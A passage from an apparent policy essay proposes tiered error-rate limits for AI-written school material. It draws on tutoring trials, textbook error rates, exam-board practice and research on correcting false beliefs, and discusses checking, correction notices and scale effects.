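This result already includes the effect of the tutors' mistakes. The AI tutors wrote their own practice problems and answer keys, and students disputed about 11% of the mathematics answers from GPT-5.4 mini, the most disputed model. Some of those students were presumably wrong, but others must have found real errors. Even with these errors, the average student gained about as much as with a human tutor.

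The study has limits that matter for schools:

- It established equivalence for the mathematics questions but not for the verbal ones.
- It measured gains immediately after the session, so it can't show whether false beliefs lasted.
- No group practised alone, so some of the gain may have come from practice and not from tutoring.
- It analysed transcripts of 1,971 AI sessions but only 135 human ones, so the human side of the comparison is less certain.

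Handshake AI, which ran and funded the study, estimated that the cheapest equivalent AI tutor costs about seven cents a session. A human tutor costs about $75 an hour, so most pupils who use an AI tutor would not otherwise have had a human one. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a British trial of LearnLM in which pupils answered the first question of the next topic correctly 66.2% of the time after supervised AI tutoring, 60.7% after human tutoring and 56.2% after written hints. The difference between AI and human tutoring could be due to chance, but the advantage over hints is very unlikely to be. A school that can afford only hints therefore gains more from the AI tutor than a school that already has human tutors.

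The harm from errors depends on the alternative in the same way.

| What pupils would otherwise use | Errors in 2,000 claims | Effect of using the AI course |
|---|---|---|
| A textbook with a 0.05% error rate | 1 | 137,700 more lasting false beliefs |
| A textbook with a 0.7% error rate | 14 | 61,200 fewer |
| Nothing | 0 | 153,000 more, but pupils also get 1,990 true claims |

In the last case, pupils would learn roughly 276 true claims for every lasting false belief if they learned true claims as readily as false ones. That ratio is good for birth years but bad for instructions about acid.

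### Requirements in three tiers

The requirements below are a proposal derived from the harm formula. No regulator has adopted them. They allow each claim the same expected weighted harm, so a claim whose error is five times as serious gets a limit one-fifth as high:

0.5% × 1 = 0.1% × 5 = 0.01% × 50

The starting point of 0.5% is a judgement. It lies within the textbook range, and a publisher can demonstrate it by checking a random sample of 600 claims and finding no errors.

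| Requirement | Safety-critical content and answer keys | Core concepts | Incidental facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum residual error rate | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Evidence | Two separate checks of every item | Expert check of every claim, or 3,000 sampled without error | 600 sampled without error |
| Claims the model doubts | Leave out unless a person confirms them | Look up or leave out | Look up or leave out |
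| Simplifications | None that changes what a pupil should do | Declare in the pupils' text | Declare there or in the teacher's notes |
| Correction after discovery | Withdraw at once, tell readers within a day | Tell readers within a week | Log now, correct at the next update |

The tiers concentrate effort where errors do the most harm. Suppose the course has 100 safety-critical claims and answers, 500 core claims and 1,400 incidental ones.

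| Content | Errors at 0.5% throughout | Weighted | Errors at the tier limits | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-critical and answer keys | 0.5 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Core concepts | 2.5 | 12.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Incidental facts | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 10 | 44.5 | 7.51 | 10 |

The number of errors falls by only a quarter, but the weighted harm falls by more than three-quarters.

Sampling one course could not prove an error rate of 0.01%, because that would take 30,000 claims without an error. Checking every item twice is more practical. If 1% of draft answers are wrong and each check misses a tenth of the errors, 1% × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01% remain. The two checks must be likely to miss different errors, so a person should do one, and the other should use a program or a trusted source. Using two language models would not be enough, because they often give the same wrong answers.

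A teacher can't sample 600 claims for one worksheet. The supplier of the lesson tool should sample claims across many worksheets, separately for each subject, and publish the results. The teacher then needs to check only the answer key, any safety instructions and the claims the tool marks as doubtful.

**Calibration and abstention.** The most useful test measures what share of the claims a tool presents as needing no check are false. That share should not exceed the limit for their tier, which is a stricter requirement than a low average calibration error. Testers should also check that each lesson covers the points it needs to. A warning attached to every reply does not count as marking doubtful claims.

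A supplier should record each confirmed error, its tier, who received it and when the correction went out. If a tool writes for individual pupils, the supplier needs to keep its output until the end of the school year so that it can trace errors, with the privacy protections that pupils' data requires. Ofqual describes how exam boards that offer on-demand tests already suspend a faulty paper until they have fixed it, and a quiz tool could do the same with a single question.

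The notice should begin with who is sending it. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports an experiment with 435 people in which a correction to an invented news story worked better when it came from a credible journalist than from an unreliable blogger, but only if readers learned who the source was before they read the correction. A message that opens with the science teacher's name should therefore work better than one that ends with it.

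Pupils and teachers both need the correction notice. In *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students’ and Teachers’ Later Reasoning*, Lithander, Geraci and colleagues (2024) told students and teachers which common beliefs about learning were false. Both groups updated their beliefs, but only the students also became better at judging examples of those beliefs in practice. A teacher who accepts a correction may still plan the next lesson around the old idea, so the supplier should replace the faulty lesson as well as announce the mistake.

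In the same study, students who reread the statements without feedback were less accurate a week later than at the start. The researchers suspect the repeated exposure caused this. Pupils who revise from an uncorrected sheet may also become less accurate, which is a good reason to withdraw the sheet quickly.

An error rate applies only to the model version and instructions that were tested. Since the British trial, Google has built LearnLM's teaching abilities into its Gemini models, and it advises anyone repeating the trial to use Gemini 2.5 Pro. The trial's low error rate is weak evidence of that model's accuracy. Newer models are usually more accurate, but some guess more often than their predecessors. A supplier should therefore retest a sample of the output whenever it changes the model, its instructions or its sources, and keep the old version available until the new one passes.

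### Are the limits stricter than human books can meet?

Some textbooks probably don't meet the 0.1% limit for core concepts. The psychology textbooks that Warne and colleagues studied had an estimated error rate of 0.16% on intelligence. A publisher of AI material could fairly ask why its course must be more accurate than textbooks already in use.

People already work to strict standards where errors matter most. Texas law requires textbooks to be free of factual errors, and Ofqual holds that "no error is ever acceptable" in an exam. Exam boards come close to the proposed limit for answer keys. They reported three mark-scheme errors across 1,430 papers in summer 2025, or about one error in 12,000 answers if each paper had 25. The true error rate is probably somewhat higher, because some errors go unreported and Cambridge OCR's physics errors were still emerging in October.

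The limits for the whole course are less demanding than they look, because the 7.51 errors they permit amount to 0.38% of claims, which is in the middle of the range for textbooks.

If a school rejects an AI course with a 0.3% error rate and buys a book with a 0.5% error rate instead, its pupils will read more errors. Schools should therefore apply the same limits to human and AI material wherever they can measure both. When nothing available meets the limits for core concepts or incidental facts, a school should choose the most accurate option and tell teachers its measured error rate. Answer keys and safety instructions should always meet their limits, since they are short enough to check in full.

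### Are they too lax for material that millions of pupils use?

Suppose ten million pupils each read 2,000 AI-written claims a year, and 0.5% of those claims are wrong. By the same formula, the pupils would together end the year with about 31 million lasting false beliefs. Human-written books with the same error rate would produce just as many, so the size of the total doesn't show that AI needs a stricter limit.

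Two other consequences of scale do affect the total. When different publishers make different mistakes, a second book can expose an error in the first. If most lessons come from a few models that share errors, pupils lose some of that protection. In the extreme case, where no false belief is ever corrected, the total rises from 31 million to 42.5 million.

Checking also becomes more worthwhile as the number of readers grows. At two minutes per claim, checking all 2,000 claims in the course takes about 67 hours. If this finds five of the ten errors, it would prevent about 46 lasting false beliefs in a class of 30, which is an hour and a half of checking for each one. Among 50,000 pupils, it would prevent 76,500, at about three seconds each. A national course therefore needs a stricter limit than one teacher's worksheet.

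Material with more than 10,000 readers should meet the 0.1% limit for incidental facts as well as core concepts. For a tool that writes individual lessons, the number of readers should include everyone who uses the tool. The 10,000 threshold is arbitrary, but with that many readers the same check takes only about 16 seconds per false belief prevented. The course with 50,000 readers could then contain about two errors instead of 7.5, and would leave about 29,000 lasting false beliefs, or 0.6 per pupil.

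By the same reasoning, the error limit for core concepts in such material should fall to 0.02%. Showing that the error rate is that low would require checking 15,000 claims without finding an error, more than seven times as many as the course contains, so a second expert review of the core claims is a more realistic requirement.
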